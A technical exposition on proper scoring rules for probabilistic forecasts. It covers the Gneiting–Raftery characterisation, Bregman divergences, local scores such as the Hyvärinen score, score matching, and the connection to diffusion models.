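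A forecaster could approximate this distribution by spreading the 0.6 over a narrow interval of width ε around zero. The density at zero is then roughly 0.6/ε, and each tenfold reduction in ε lowers the expected loss by about 0.6 × log 10, or 1.38. The expected loss has no lower limit, so there is no best forecast. The logarithmic score is still strictly proper, because propriety compares forecasts only when the truth belongs to the same class, and here it does not. According to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the report version of their 2007 article, the problem came up at a forecasting challenge in Southampton in April 2005. When the predicted quantities take discrete values, the logarithmic score encourages entrants to place artificially tall spikes of density on those values.

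One remedy is to change the reference measure, which determines the size of a set of outcomes when we calculate a density. If the point zero has size 1 and positive amounts keep their ordinary length, the rainfall forecast has a density of 0.6 at zero and a loss of 0.51 on a dry day. The units for positive amounts do not affect comparisons between forecasters. Measuring rain in inches instead of millimetres multiplies every density at positive amounts by 25.4, which lowers every forecaster's loss on a wet day by 3.23. Gneiting and Raftery mention this kind of mixed reference measure but prefer to score the cumulative distribution directly, as the CRPS does.

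They also give suitable classes for the common scores. The table adapts three of them, with F for the cumulative distribution of the forecast.

| Score | Loss | Strictly proper for | A distribution outside the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −log p(y) | Distributions with a density for a fixed reference measure and finite entropy | The rainfall forecast, if the reference measure is length |
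| Quadratic | ∫p(x)² dx − 2p(y) | Densities for which ∫p(x)² dx is finite | The density 1/(2√x) between 0 and 1 |
| CRPS | ∫(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | Distributions on the real line with a finite mean | The Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a mean |

The CRPS remains proper on the class of all distributions on the real line, but not strictly proper. If the true distribution is Cauchy, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, so forecasting the true distribution gives the same expected score as any other forecast.

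### Infinite and undefined expected losses

To average a loss that can be positive or negative, we average the positive part and the negative part separately and subtract. If only one of these averages is infinite, the expected loss is plus or minus infinity. If both are infinite, the difference is undefined. A function is quasi-integrable under Q if at most one of the two averages is infinite. The general definition of a scoring rule requires S(P,y), as a function of y, to be quasi-integrable under every Q in the class, so that the expected loss S(P,Q) always exists.

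This condition can fail even for a familiar score. Adding y to a loss does not change the forecaster's incentives as long as y has a finite mean. Under a Cauchy distribution, however, the positive and negative parts of y both have infinite expectations, so the modified score may have no expected value even if the original had one. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore treat two scores as equivalent only if the added term has a finite expectation under every distribution in the class.

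The general theorem also assumes that the score is regular. In the loss convention, this means that S(Q,Q) is finite for every Q, and that S(P,Q) is finite or +∞ for any other P.

Regularity allows a wrong forecast to have an infinite expected loss, as can happen with the logarithmic score. Suppose the truth is a standard Cauchy distribution and the forecast is a standard normal. The loss is y²/2 plus a constant, and y² has an infinite mean under the Cauchy distribution, so the expected loss is infinite. The honest forecast has a finite expected loss of log 4π, or about 2.53. If the truth is normal and the forecast is Cauchy, the expected loss is also finite.

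An infinite expected loss for the honest forecast is more damaging, because the divergence S(P,Q) − S(Q,Q) is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. For example, the density 1/(x(log x)²) for x above e integrates to 1, but its expected logarithmic loss is infinite even when the forecast is that same density. Regularity excludes such distributions from the class.

### Slopes as functions of the outcome

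In the finite theorem, a supergradient h has one entry per outcome, and the formula uses its product with a probability vector q, the sum Σ hⱼqⱼ. This sum is the expected value of h when outcomes follow q. For general outcomes, therefore, a supergradient at P is a function h_P(y) of the outcome, and its expected value E_Q[h_P] takes the place of the sum. The function h_P is a supergradient of the concave function H at P if

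H(P) + E_Q[h_P] − E_P[h_P] ≥ H(Q) for every Q in the class.

As before, the left-hand side is a plane that touches H at P and lies nowhere below it.

Ovcharov (2015), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences*, describes two spaces. The first is the span of the class, which contains every combination a₁P₁ + … + aₙPₙ of its distributions with real coefficients. It includes differences such as Q − P, which are not distributions because they give some outcomes negative weight. The second is its dual space of integrable functions, which have a finite expected value under every distribution in the class. An integrable function f maps the combination above to the number a₁E_{P₁}[f] + … + aₙE_{Pₙ}[f]. When there are finitely many outcomes, elements of both spaces are lists with one number per outcome, so the finite theory doesn't need to distinguish the spaces.

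Enlarging the class of distributions shrinks the set of integrable functions. If the class contains every distribution on the real line, only bounded functions are integrable. If it contains every distribution with a finite mean, y is integrable but y² is not. If it contains only normal distributions and their finite mixtures, y² and eʸ are integrable. The choice of class therefore limits which slopes, and hence which scores, are available.

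When H has several supergradients at P, a scoring rule must use one of them. A selection of supergradients picks one function h_P for each P. When H is smooth enough, its slope at P determines h_P up to a constant. The slope from P towards Q is the derivative of H((1 − t)P + tQ) at t = 0, which equals E_Q[h_P] − E_P[h_P].

For example, the quadratic score uses H(P) = −∫p(x)² dx. Its initial rate of change towards Q is −2∫p(x)(q(x) − p(x)) dx, so we can take h_P(y) = −2p(y). Used alone as a loss, this function would reward overconfidence. If the truth is a standard normal, the honest forecast has an expected density of 0.28 at the outcome, while a uniform forecast between −0.1 and 0.1 has about 0.40 and so would get a lower expected loss. A proper score needs an additional term that depends on P but not on the outcome, which the general theorem provides.

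### The general theorem

Gneiting and Raftery proved that a regular scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a concave, finite function H on the class, with a supergradient h_P at each P, for which

S(P,y) = H(P) + h_P(y) − E_P[h_P].

The scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave. The theorem covers any outcome space on which probabilities can be defined, and the proof for finite outcome spaces still works when expectations replace the sums.

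If S has this form, averaging over outcomes drawn from Q gives

S(P,Q) = H(P) + E_Q[h_P] − E_P[h_P] ≥ H(Q),

by the definition of a supergradient, with equality when P = Q.

Conversely, suppose S is regular and proper, and let H(Q) = S(Q,Q). Then H is finite because S is regular, and concave because S is proper. The function h_P(y) = S(P,y) is a supergradient of H at P. Since E_P[h_P] = H(P), the supergradient inequality becomes S(P,Q) ≥ H(Q), which holds because S is proper, and the formula reduces to S(P,y) = S(P,y).

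The earlier argument about straight segments of H, which settles strict propriety, also applies unchanged.

For the quadratic entropy, E_P[h_P] is −2∫p(x)² dx, so the theorem gives a loss of ∫p(x)² dx − 2p(y), as in the table. The first term penalizes concentrated densities. It equals 5 for the uniform forecast between −0.1 and 0.1, which is much more than the gain from a higher density at the outcome.

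The extra term disappears for some entropies, such as H(P) = −‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the square root of ∫p(x)² dx. Its slope function is −p(y)/‖p‖, whose expected value under P is H(P), so the slope function is itself the spherical score. This happens because multiplying p by a positive number multiplies H by the same number. McCarthy, and later Hendrickson and Buehler, extended every entropy to positive multiples of distributions by setting H(λP) = λH(P). Ovcharov favours this extension because it gives propriety a simple geometric meaning, which is that a score is proper exactly when S(P,y) is a supergradient of the extended entropy. The characterisation that uses only distributions is easier to prove but needs the extra term.

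### Why densities have no interior

The theorem turns a concave function into a score only if the function has a supergradient at every distribution in the class. *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Ovcharov, 2018) covers when a supergradient exists and when it is unique.

Even with two outcomes, an entropy can have many supergradients or none at the boundary, where one outcome has probability zero. The Brier entropy p(1 − p) has a slope of 1 at p = 0. Since probabilities cannot be negative, a line that touches the curve there only has to stay above it on one side, so any slope of 1 or more will do. The rule therefore remains strictly proper whether the penalty for saying that rain is impossible, when it then rains, is 1, 50 or a million. The logarithmic entropy has no supergradient at p = 0, because the curve is vertical there and no line of finite slope through that point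 stays above it. Ovcharov shows that, in general, the extended entropy has either no supergradient or infinitely many at a boundary point, if we allow every linear function on the span as a candidate.

With finitely many outcomes, these points matter little, since any forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is in the interior. But for densities on the real line, an interior point would have to be a density p that stays nonnegative when we move it a short distance in any direction, including −r for any other density r. Let p be the standard normal density and r the Cauchy density. At x = 5, p is about 0.0000015 and one thousandth of r is about 0.000012, so subtracting even a thousandth of r makes the result negative. Subtracting only a millionth of r makes it negative at x = 6.

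For every density there is another whose tail is relatively heavier, so starting with a heavier-tailed density does not help. Ovcharov proves this by dividing space into shells, each twice as wide as the one before. Let aₖ be the probability of shell k, and rₖ the total probability of that shell and all those beyond it. The values aₖ/√rₖ still have a finite sum, so after rescaling they are the shell probabilities of some distribution. They exceed the original probabilities by a factor of 1/√rₖ, which grows without limit as rₖ goes to zero. The set of non-negative integrable functions therefore has an empty interior, so every density is a boundary point.

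The set of densities has no interior, so one cannot use ordinary calculus, which defines a derivative at a point by moving in every direction. The quadratic entropy −∫p(x)² dx is also defined when p takes negative values, so one can extend it to a larger set with an interior, differentiate there, and return to densities. The logarithmic entropy cannot be extended this way, because t log t has a vertical tangent at t = 0 and therefore has no convex extension to negative t. The entropy of the Hyvärinen score, which depends on derivatives of the log density, has a similar problem.

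Ovcharov replaces the interior with a weaker notion, the quasi-interior. At each density p, some directions allow movement both forwards and backwards. For example, we can add or subtract a small amount of any function whose tails are no heavier than those of p. A density belongs to the quasi-interior if only the zero function, among integrable functions, averages to zero along all these two-way directions. Functions that differ only on a set of measure zero count as the same. At such a density, if the slope of the extended entropy in every permitted direction is the average of the same integrable function along that direction, then that function is the only integrable supergradient. This is because a plane above H that touches it at p must have the same slope as H along each two-way direction. Any two integrable supergradients therefore agree along all these directions, so they must be the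 same function.

Ovcharov applies this to the logarithmic score on a class of continuous, positive densities whose tails lie between two power laws. The lower bound on the tails keeps −log p(y) from growing faster than a logarithm, so its expectation is finite under every density in the class. On this class, the logarithmic score is the only integrable supergradient of its extended entropy. The class excludes normal distributions, whose tails fall faster than any power. The same result holds for the Hyvärinen score on a different class that includes them. Uniqueness depends on requiring integrability, because the logarithmic entropy has other supergradients that are abstract linear functions. These cannot serve as scores of this kind because they are not functions of the outcome with finite expectations.

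An integrable supergradient can also fail to exist in the middle of an apparently reasonable class. With finitely many outcomes, misclassification error has an entropy of 1 minus the largest probability. The natural counterpart for continuous densities on the interval from 0 to 1 is, apart from the constant, H(P) = −max p(x), which is concave. Suppose p has a single peak at x₀, and h is an integrable supergradient of H at P, shifted by a constant so that E_P[h] = H(P). Mixing p with a small bump away from x₀ lowers the peak only in proportion to the weight that p loses, so the supergradient inequality requires the average of h over every such bump to be at least zero. Then h is non-negative almost everywhere, which contradicts E_P[h] = H(P) because H(P) is negative. The slope of H at P depends only on how the density changes at x₀, and it would take an infinitely narrow spike to express that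 as an average over outcomes. If p instead has a flat top of positive width w, the function equal to −1/w on the top and 0 elsewhere is a supergradient.

### Bregman divergences between distributions

The divergence of a score is the gap between its entropy and a touching plane. A functional Bregman divergence is the same gap for any convex function G on distributions, or on a larger convex set within their span. With a selection of subgradients g_P, which are slopes of planes that touch G from below, it equals

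D(P,Q) = G(Q) − G(P) − (E_Q[g_P] − E_P[g_P]).

For unnormalized members of the span, the expectations mean the corresponding integrals. Setting G = −H and g_P = −h_P gives S(P,Q) − H(Q) = d(P,Q), so every divergence of a regular proper score is a functional Bregman divergence. Ovcharov's definition puts the truth first, but here the prediction P comes first. The plane touches G at P, and the divergence is the gap between G and the plane at the truth Q.

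For the logarithmic score, G(P) = ∫p log p, and its slope function is g_P(y) = log p(y) + 1. Substituting these gives

D(P,Q) = ∫q log(q/p) + ∫p − ∫q.

For probability densities, the last two integrals are both 1, so they cancel and leave the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For unnormalized functions they do not cancel, and the divergence depends on how we extended the entropy beyond distributions. Under McCarthy's extension, for instance, multiplying the prediction by a constant leaves the divergence unchanged.

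Bregman divergences are usually asymmetric. Ovcharov considered a broad family of smooth entropies that depend on an integral of some function of p(x). Within this family, the only symmetric divergence that can distinguish two probability densities is, up to scale, the integral of (p(x) − q(x))², possibly with different weights for different outcomes. Kernel scores also have symmetric divergences, but their entropies depend on pairs of outcomes and fall outside this family.

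Every convex function has a second description in terms of its slopes. The convex conjugate of G is

G*(f) = the largest value of E_P[f] − G(P) over all P,

where f is a function of the outcome. It is the smallest amount we must subtract from the expected value of f to obtain a plane that lies nowhere above G. For G(P) = ∫p log p, the largest value occurs at the density proportional to e^f, so

G*(f) = log ∫e^{f(x)} dx,

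provided the integral is finite. To see why, let Z be this integral and R the distribution with density e^f/Z. Then E_P[f] − ∫p log p equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence ∫p log(p/r), where r is the density of R. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P = R.

For two outcomes, Gruber illustrates the conjugate with curves familiar from machine learning. The slope of p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the logit, u = log(p/(1 − p)), and the conjugate as a function of u is softplus, log(1 + eᵘ). The slope of softplus at u is p. Suppose the prediction is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The two logits are 2.20 and 0. At 0, softplus has a value of 0.69 and a slope of 0.5, so its tangent there reaches 1.79 at 2.20. Softplus equals 2.30 at 2.20, and the gap between it and the tangent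 is 0.51, the same as the divergence.

With probabilities, the tangent touches the curve at the prediction, and we measure the gap at the truth. Using logits swaps these two points, so the tangent touches at the truth and we measure the gap at the prediction. Gruber extends this swap from Bregman divergences on vectors to functional Bregman divergences, and uses it to split a model's expected error into bias and variance.

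### Which divergences come from a proper score

There are many ways to measure how far apart two distributions are, and it would be convenient to turn any of them into a score. Gneiting and Raftery called it an interesting problem to find out when this is possible and to find the score when it is. Comparing two predictions for the same truth gives a test. If d comes from a proper score and the terms are finite, the entropy of Q cancels:

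d(P,Q) − d(P′,Q) = E_Q[S(P,y) − S(P′,y)].

The difference must therefore be the expected value under Q of some function of the outcome, and that function may depend on P and P′ but not on Q.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that d is never negative, that d(Q,Q) = 0, and that some reference prediction P′ has a finite divergence from every Q in the class. If d(P,Q) − d(P′,Q) equals E_Q[f_P] for a function f_P, let S(P,y) = f_P(y). Then S(P,Q) = d(P,Q) − d(P′,Q) and S(Q,Q) = −d(P′,Q), so S(P,Q) − S(Q,Q) = d(P,Q). The score S is therefore proper and has divergence d. A different reference P′ would change S only by a function of the outcome, and *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) notes that two scores that differ only in this way have the same divergence.

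For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the difference is E_Q[log p′(y) − log p(y)], so it passes, and the test recovers the logarithmic score up to an outcome-only term. The squared MMD also passes. It is the squared distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² between the average feature vectors of the two distributions. Subtracting the same expression for P′ leaves

‖μ_P‖² − ‖μ_P′‖² − 2(μ_P − μ_P′)·μ_Q.

The term ‖μ_Q‖², which is not linear in Q, has cancelled. Since μ_Q is the average feature vector of outcomes drawn from Q, the whole expression is an expectation under Q.

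Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With two outcomes it is |p − q|. The table compares a prediction of 0.5 with a prediction of 0, using total variation and then squared distance.

| True probability q | Difference in total variation | Difference in squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
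| 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

An expected value under Q is linear in q, so the middle entry must be the average of the other two. This is true for squared distance, the divergence of the binary Brier loss. Total variation cannot be the divergence of a proper score, because its middle entry is −0.5 and the average of the other two is 0. The unsquared MMD cannot be one either, because with two outcomes it can be proportional to |p − q|.

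A common mistake is to take a distance between distributions and replace the unknown true distribution with the single outcome that occurred. With total variation, this gives the absolute error |p − y|, which rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery discuss another example, which uses a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On the real line, the squared version gives the average squared distance between the outcome and a draw from the forecast. If the true distribution is a standard normal, forecasting it has an expected loss of 2, while putting all the probability on zero has an expected loss of 1. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular measure for image generators, uses the same kind of distance.

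Total variation is an f-divergence, meaning it has the form ∫p f(q/p) for a convex function f. Other f-divergences include the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which f(r) = r log r. Waghmare and Ziegel, citing a 1991 paper by Csiszár, report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper score.

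For smooth f and at least three outcomes, the test shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, up to a constant factor. If d(P,Q) − d(P′,Q) is linear in Q for any two predictions P and P′, then d(P,Q) must have the same curvature in Q for every P. For outcome j, the curvature of an f-divergence is f″(qⱼ/pⱼ)/pⱼ. With r = qⱼ/pⱼ, this equals r f″(r)/qⱼ, which is independent of pⱼ only if r f″(r) is constant. The solutions are multiples of r log r plus a linear term, and the linear term contributes nothing when f(1) = 0. With two outcomes, the probabilities cannot vary separately, so the argument needs more work. *Information Measures* (2014) proves the result for any finite number of outcomes, including two.

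The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫p log(p/q), is also an f-divergence, but the difference between its values for two predictions p and p′ contains ∫(p′ − p) log q. This term is not linear in Q, so the divergence fails the test. It is a Bregman divergence only if the prediction and the truth are swapped.

A distance that fails the test can still rank predictions in the same order as a proper score. The MMD ranks them in the same order as its square, which is the divergence of a proper score. With two outcomes, squaring the total variation gives the divergence of the Brier loss. For densities, however, Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1985 result by Nau which implies that no proper score ranks all predictions in the same order as total variation for every true distribution, and that the same holds for the Hellinger distance.

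### What the theorem does not supply

The general theorem gives a formula for every regular proper score, but not a way to calculate it. The formula requires h_P(y) for the observed outcome y, as well as H(P) and E_P[h_P], which depend on the whole predicted distribution. For example, the quadratic score of an image model contains the integral of p(x)² over all possible images, which is as impractical to compute as the Brier loss's sum over all possible passages of text. In the logarithmic score, the extra terms cancel, leaving −log p(y), but this still requires the model to provide a density.

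Whether a score is usable depends on H and on what the model can output. For the squared MMD, H(P) and h_P(y) are both averages over draws from P, so we can estimate the score even if the model can only generate samples.

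## Scores that need the model's density

For a forecast with density p and an outcome y, the logarithmic loss is −log p(y), the quadratic loss is ∫p(x)² dx − 2p(y), and the spherical loss is −p(y)/√(∫p(x)² dx). The logarithmic loss needs only the density at the outcome, while the other two also need the integral of the squared density over all possible outcomes.

For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, this integral is 1/(2σ√π), or 0.28 when σ = 1. The table gives the losses of a standard normal forecast for three outcomes.

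| Outcome | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | −0.52 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The quadratic and spherical losses are nearly the same for an outcome of 5 as for one of 10, because the forecast density is close to zero at both. The logarithmic loss keeps growing as the density falls, so a single outcome far from the forecast can dominate its average.

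The integral of p(x)² is also the expected density of a draw from the forecast, so a model that can generate samples and evaluate their densities can estimate the integral by averaging those densities. This estimate is of little use in many dimensions. For 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates, the integral is about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰, and if each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, it is about 10⁴⁵⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent either number. The logarithmic loss avoids this problem because it is a sum of 1,000 moderate terms.

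Waghmare and Ziegel describe a family of scores that shows where the integral comes from. Any concave, differentiable function f gives an entropy ∫f(p(x)) dx, and the general theorem turns it into the score

S(P,y) = f′(p(y)) + ∫[f(p(x)) − p(x)f′(p(x))] dx.

Setting f(u) = −u² gives the quadratic score. With f(u) = −u log u, the integrand is p(x), which integrates to 1 for every forecast, so the integral does not need to be computed.

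### Why the logarithmic score is alone

A score is local of order k if it depends on the forecast only through the density and its first k derivatives at the outcome. The logarithmic score is local of order zero. For three or more classes, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that uses just the probability of the class that occurred, and the general theorem gives the same result for densities.

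Suppose a proper score has the form S(P,y) = s(y,p(y)), where s is smooth in its second argument, and write s′ for the derivative in that argument. The entropy is H(P) = ∫s(x,p(x))p(x) dx. Differentiating the integrand with respect to p(x) gives the slope function

h_P(y) = s(y,p(y)) + p(y)s′(y,p(y)).

The theorem then gives

S(P,y) = s(y,p(y)) + p(y)s′(y,p(y)) − ∫p(x)²s′(x,p(x)) dx.

But S(P,y) is s(y,p(y)), so the last two terms must cancel. Hence p(y)s′(y,p(y)) equals the integral, which is the same for every y.

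This constant might still differ between forecasts. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, in *Proper local scoring rules*, rule this out by taking any two densities and constructing a third that agrees with the first at one point and with the second at another. The third density has a single constant, so the first two must share it. Therefore u s′(y,u) = −c for every positive u, and

s(y,u) = −c log u + a(y).

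The score is proper only if c is not negative. The term a(y) depends only on the outcome, so it does not affect propriety. The argument requires that the class of densities include the third density, and a small parametric family usually does not.

Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, cite Bernardo's view that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. Others want a score to reward probability placed near the outcome. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees. Two forecasts gave that value the same density, but one put the rest of its probability between 18 and 22 degrees and the other put it below freezing. Both get the same logarithmic score, but the first gets a better CRPS. Ehm and Gneiting consider the two demands incompatible and find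 neither clearly more compelling.

### Comparing gradients instead of densities

Many models specify a density only up to a constant factor. They provide a positive function u(x), and the density is p(x) = u(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the integral of u. The logarithmic loss is then log Z − log u(y). Without log Z, a model could reduce its loss by making u larger everywhere, but computing Z requires integrating u over all outcomes, which is usually infeasible for images.

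The gradient of log p does not involve Z, because log Z is the same for every x. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed fitting a model by minimising the expected squared distance between the gradients of the model's log density and the data's log density. The method is called score matching because statisticians also call this gradient the "score", a use of the word unrelated to scoring rules.

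The data's gradient is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the part of the objective that depends on the model. In one dimension, let a = (log p)′ for the forecast and b = (log q)′ for the truth. Half the expected squared distance is

½∫q(a − b)² dx = ½∫qa² dx − ∫qab dx + ½∫qb² dx.

The last term does not depend on the forecast. In the middle term, qb equals q′, and integrating by parts gives

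−∫aq′ dx = ∫a′q dx − [aq],

where the bracket is the value of aq at the upper end of the range minus its value at the lower end. If the bracket is zero, everything that depends on the forecast is an expected value under Q of a function of the outcome. That function is the Hyvärinen score,

S(P,y) = (log p)″(y) + ½((log p)′(y))².

For outcomes with several coordinates, the second derivative becomes the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate, and the square becomes the squared length of the gradient. The entropy is −½∫qb² dx, which is −½ times the Fisher information. Some authors double the score, which makes no substantive difference.

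Keeping the boundary terms gives the exact divergence:

S(P,Q) − S(Q,Q) = ½∫q(a − b)² dx + [q(a − b)].

The score is therefore proper on a class of distributions if, for every pair in the class, q(a − b) goes to zero at both ends of the range and the integrals are finite. Normal distributions meet these conditions because a and b grow only linearly while q falls much faster. Waghmare and Ziegel state a stronger requirement, that the gradient itself vanish at infinity, which would exclude normal distributions.

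### The normal distribution

The log density of a normal forecast with mean μ and variance σ² is −(y − μ)²/(2σ²) − log(σ√(2π)). Its first derivative is −(y − μ)/σ² and its second is −1/σ², so

S(P,y) = (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ².

Taking the first derivative of the log density removes the normalising constant, σ√(2π). If the true distribution has mean m and variance v, the expected score is (v + (m − μ)²)/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ², which is lowest at μ = m and σ² = v.

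The Hyvärinen score penalises overconfidence, relative to underconfidence, much more than the logarithmic score does. In the earlier example, the true variance is 4 and the forecast has the right mean. Stating a variance of 1 adds 1.125 to the expected Hyvärinen score, and stating 16 adds 0.070, a ratio of 16 to 1. The same two errors add 0.81 and 0.32 to the expected logarithmic score.

*Proper local scoring rules* includes an example in which dropping the normalising constant makes a difficult problem easy. Measurements follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but an instrument records a value x only with probability k(x). The density of the recorded values is proportional to k(x)exp(−(x − θ)²/2), and its normalising constant depends on θ through an integral that usually has no closed form. Minimising the Hyvärinen score gives the estimate of θ directly, as the average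 of xᵢ − (log k)′(xᵢ) over the recorded values. If k(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), for example, each recorded value xᵢ is reduced by 1 − k(xᵢ), the probability that the instrument would have missed it.

The gradient of the log density also loses information. Ehm and Gneiting adapt an example from the statistician Peter Huber, in which a density has a bump on each side of x = 0 and is zero at that point. Changing the share of probability in each bump multiplies the density on each side by a constant, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Densities that differ only in these shares therefore get the same Hyvärinen score, so the score is not strictly proper on a class that contains them. It is strictly proper on Ehm and Gneiting's main class of positive, smooth densities with light tails.

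The Hyvärinen score can come close to the same failure even when the densities are positive everywhere. Suppose the truth is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −5 and 5 and variance 1, and the forecast gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This error worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 0.51 but the expected Hyvärinen score by less than 0.00001, because the gradients of the two log densities differ noticeably only near zero, where almost no data fall.

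### Bounded domains

The boundary term can be large when outcomes have a limited range. For example, waiting times cannot be negative, and an exponential forecast for them has density λe^(−λy). The log density has first derivative −λ and second derivative zero, so the Hyvärinen score is λ²/2 whatever the outcome. A forecaster would do best to state the smallest λ allowed, regardless of the evidence. The score fails because the true density does not vanish at zero.

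Multiplying the squared difference of gradients by a weight w(x) that is zero at the boundary solves the problem. In one dimension, integration by parts then gives the loss

½w(y)a(y)² + (wa)′(y), where a = (log p)′.

Hyvärinen's later version for non-negative data uses w(x) = x². For the exponential forecast, the loss becomes ½λ²y² − 2λy. If the true rate is θ, the expected loss is (λ/θ − 1)² − 1, which is lowest at λ = θ.

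Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula (2026), in *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains*, derive such weights instead of assuming them. They start from minimum probability flow, which compares the model's density at each data point with its density at neighbouring points. The comparison uses only ratios, so the normalising constant cancels. As the neighbourhoods shrink, the objective converges to weighted score matching, with a weight that depends on the neighbourhoods' size and shape. In several dimensions the weight is a matrix, and every sufficiently smooth positive definite weight can arise this way.

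Not every smooth, positive weight is suitable. A constant weight fails for the exponential distribution. Shetty and colleagues give a separate boundary condition. In one dimension, q(x)w(x)(log p)′(x) must go to zero at a finite boundary. Under this and some integrability conditions, their loss is a strictly proper local score of order two. One way to satisfy the boundary condition is to take a barrier function, a convex function that becomes very steep at the edge of the domain, and use the inverse of its matrix of second derivatives as the weight. On the half-line, for example, the barrier −log x has second derivative 1/x², so the weight is x².

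They tested two kinds of barrier on data simulated from a truncated normal distribution and a Dirichlet distribution, whose outcomes are lists of proportions that sum to 1. With 800 samples, one of the two barriers had the lowest median error for each model and beat the competing score-matching methods in at least 42 of 50 parameter settings. Neither barrier was always better, so propriety alone does not determine which weight to choose.

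### Why the orders are even

The Hyvärinen score compares first derivatives but uses a second derivative at the outcome. The general theorem explains why. Write z for (log p)′, and consider entropies of the form H(P) = ∫K(x,z(x))p(x) dx, where K is concave in z. Let K_z be the derivative of K with respect to z. Calculating the slope requires one integration by parts, and if the boundary terms vanish, the resulting score is

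S(P,y) = K − zK_z − (d/dy)K_z.

The choice K = −½z² gives the Hyvärinen score. The last term contains the derivative of z, which is the second derivative of log p, unless K is linear in z. But if K = α(x) + β(x)z, the score reduces to α(y) − β′(y), which does not depend on the forecast. This construction therefore cannot produce a score of order one. Ehm and Gneiting prove that the only smooth proper scores of order at most one are logarithmic, apart from terms that depend only on the outcome.

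Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen extend the pattern to higher derivatives. They show that entropies involving the first t derivatives of the density lead to scores of order 2t, and that new scores exist for every positive even order and for no odd order. Multiplying the density by a constant does not change any of these scores. Adding a multiple of the logarithmic score to one of them gives another local score of the same order, but this score needs the normalising constant. For order two, Ehm and Gneiting prove that, under their smoothness conditions, every local proper score is the sum of a score derived from an entropy of the form above and a multiple of the logarithmic score.

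They also propose the log cosh score, a more robust alternative to the Hyvärinen score that uses K = −log cosh z. This function grows only linearly for large z, so outliers have less influence. They compared several scores on 23,691 forecasts of surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest from 2000. All three types of forecast started from five runs of weather models. One was a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the runs. The other two corrected the runs statistically, one with a mixture of normal distributions and the other with a single normal distribution. The table gives the average losses, with the Hyvärinen score halved to match the formula used here.

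| Score | Uncorrected runs | Corrected, mixture | Corrected, single normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 21.4 | 2.502 | 2.486 |
| Hyvärinen | 5,700 | −0.057 | −0.059 |
| Log cosh | 0.230 | −0.057 | −0.060 |
| Quadratic | 0.194 | −0.101 | −0.103 |
| Spherical | −0.217 | −0.319 | −0.320 |

All five scores rank the forecasts in the same order. The Hyvärinen score of the uncorrected forecast is very large because its formula divides by σ⁴, and σ is very small when the five runs happen to be close together.

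For discrete outcomes, where derivatives are unavailable, *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) describes proper scores that depend only on the probabilities of the outcome and its neighbours, such as the next higher and lower count. All of these except the logarithmic score use ratios of probabilities, so the normalising constant cancels again.

### From score matching to diffusion models

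For an image with a million pixel values, the Hyvärinen score needs a million second derivatives. Denoising score matching avoids them by adding noise to the data. Draw a clean image X, add normal noise with variance σ² to every coordinate to obtain Y, and let m be the density of the noisy images. The method relies on Tweedie's formula, which Leban (2025), in *Energy-Tweedie*, states as

E[X | Y = y] = y + σ²∇log m(y).

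The guess of the clean image with the lowest expected squared error is the noisy image plus σ² times the gradient of the log density of noisy images.

Now train a network g to minimise the average of ‖g(Y) − (X − Y)/σ²‖². For a given Y, the average of the target (X − Y)/σ² is ∇log m(Y), by Tweedie's formula. The expected loss is therefore

E‖g(Y) − ∇log m(Y)‖² + a constant.

If g is the gradient of a predicted log density, the first term is twice the divergence of the Hyvärinen score, with the noisy distribution as the truth. Training needs only pairs of clean and noisy images, not second derivatives or a normalising constant. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, sum this loss over many noise levels. Many predict the added noise, which is the same task after rescaling.

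This equivalence is exact for the noisy distribution at each noise level, but only approximate for the clean one. Suppose the clean data are normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. At y = 5, the noisy gradient is −5/5 = −1, and Tweedie's formula gives the correct denoised value, 4. The clean gradient is −5/4 = −1.25. With a noise variance of 0.25, the noisy gradient is −1.18. Leban also describes extrapolating from two noise levels to zero noise, which gives −1.24 in this example.

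A strictly proper score for the noisy distribution still identifies the clean one in principle, because adding the same normal noise to two different distributions never makes them identical. But in practice, a network that outputs an arbitrary vector at each point may not be the gradient of any log density, and then there is no predicted distribution to score. The generated images also come from a simulation with a finite number of steps, and the training loss does not measure the errors this introduces.

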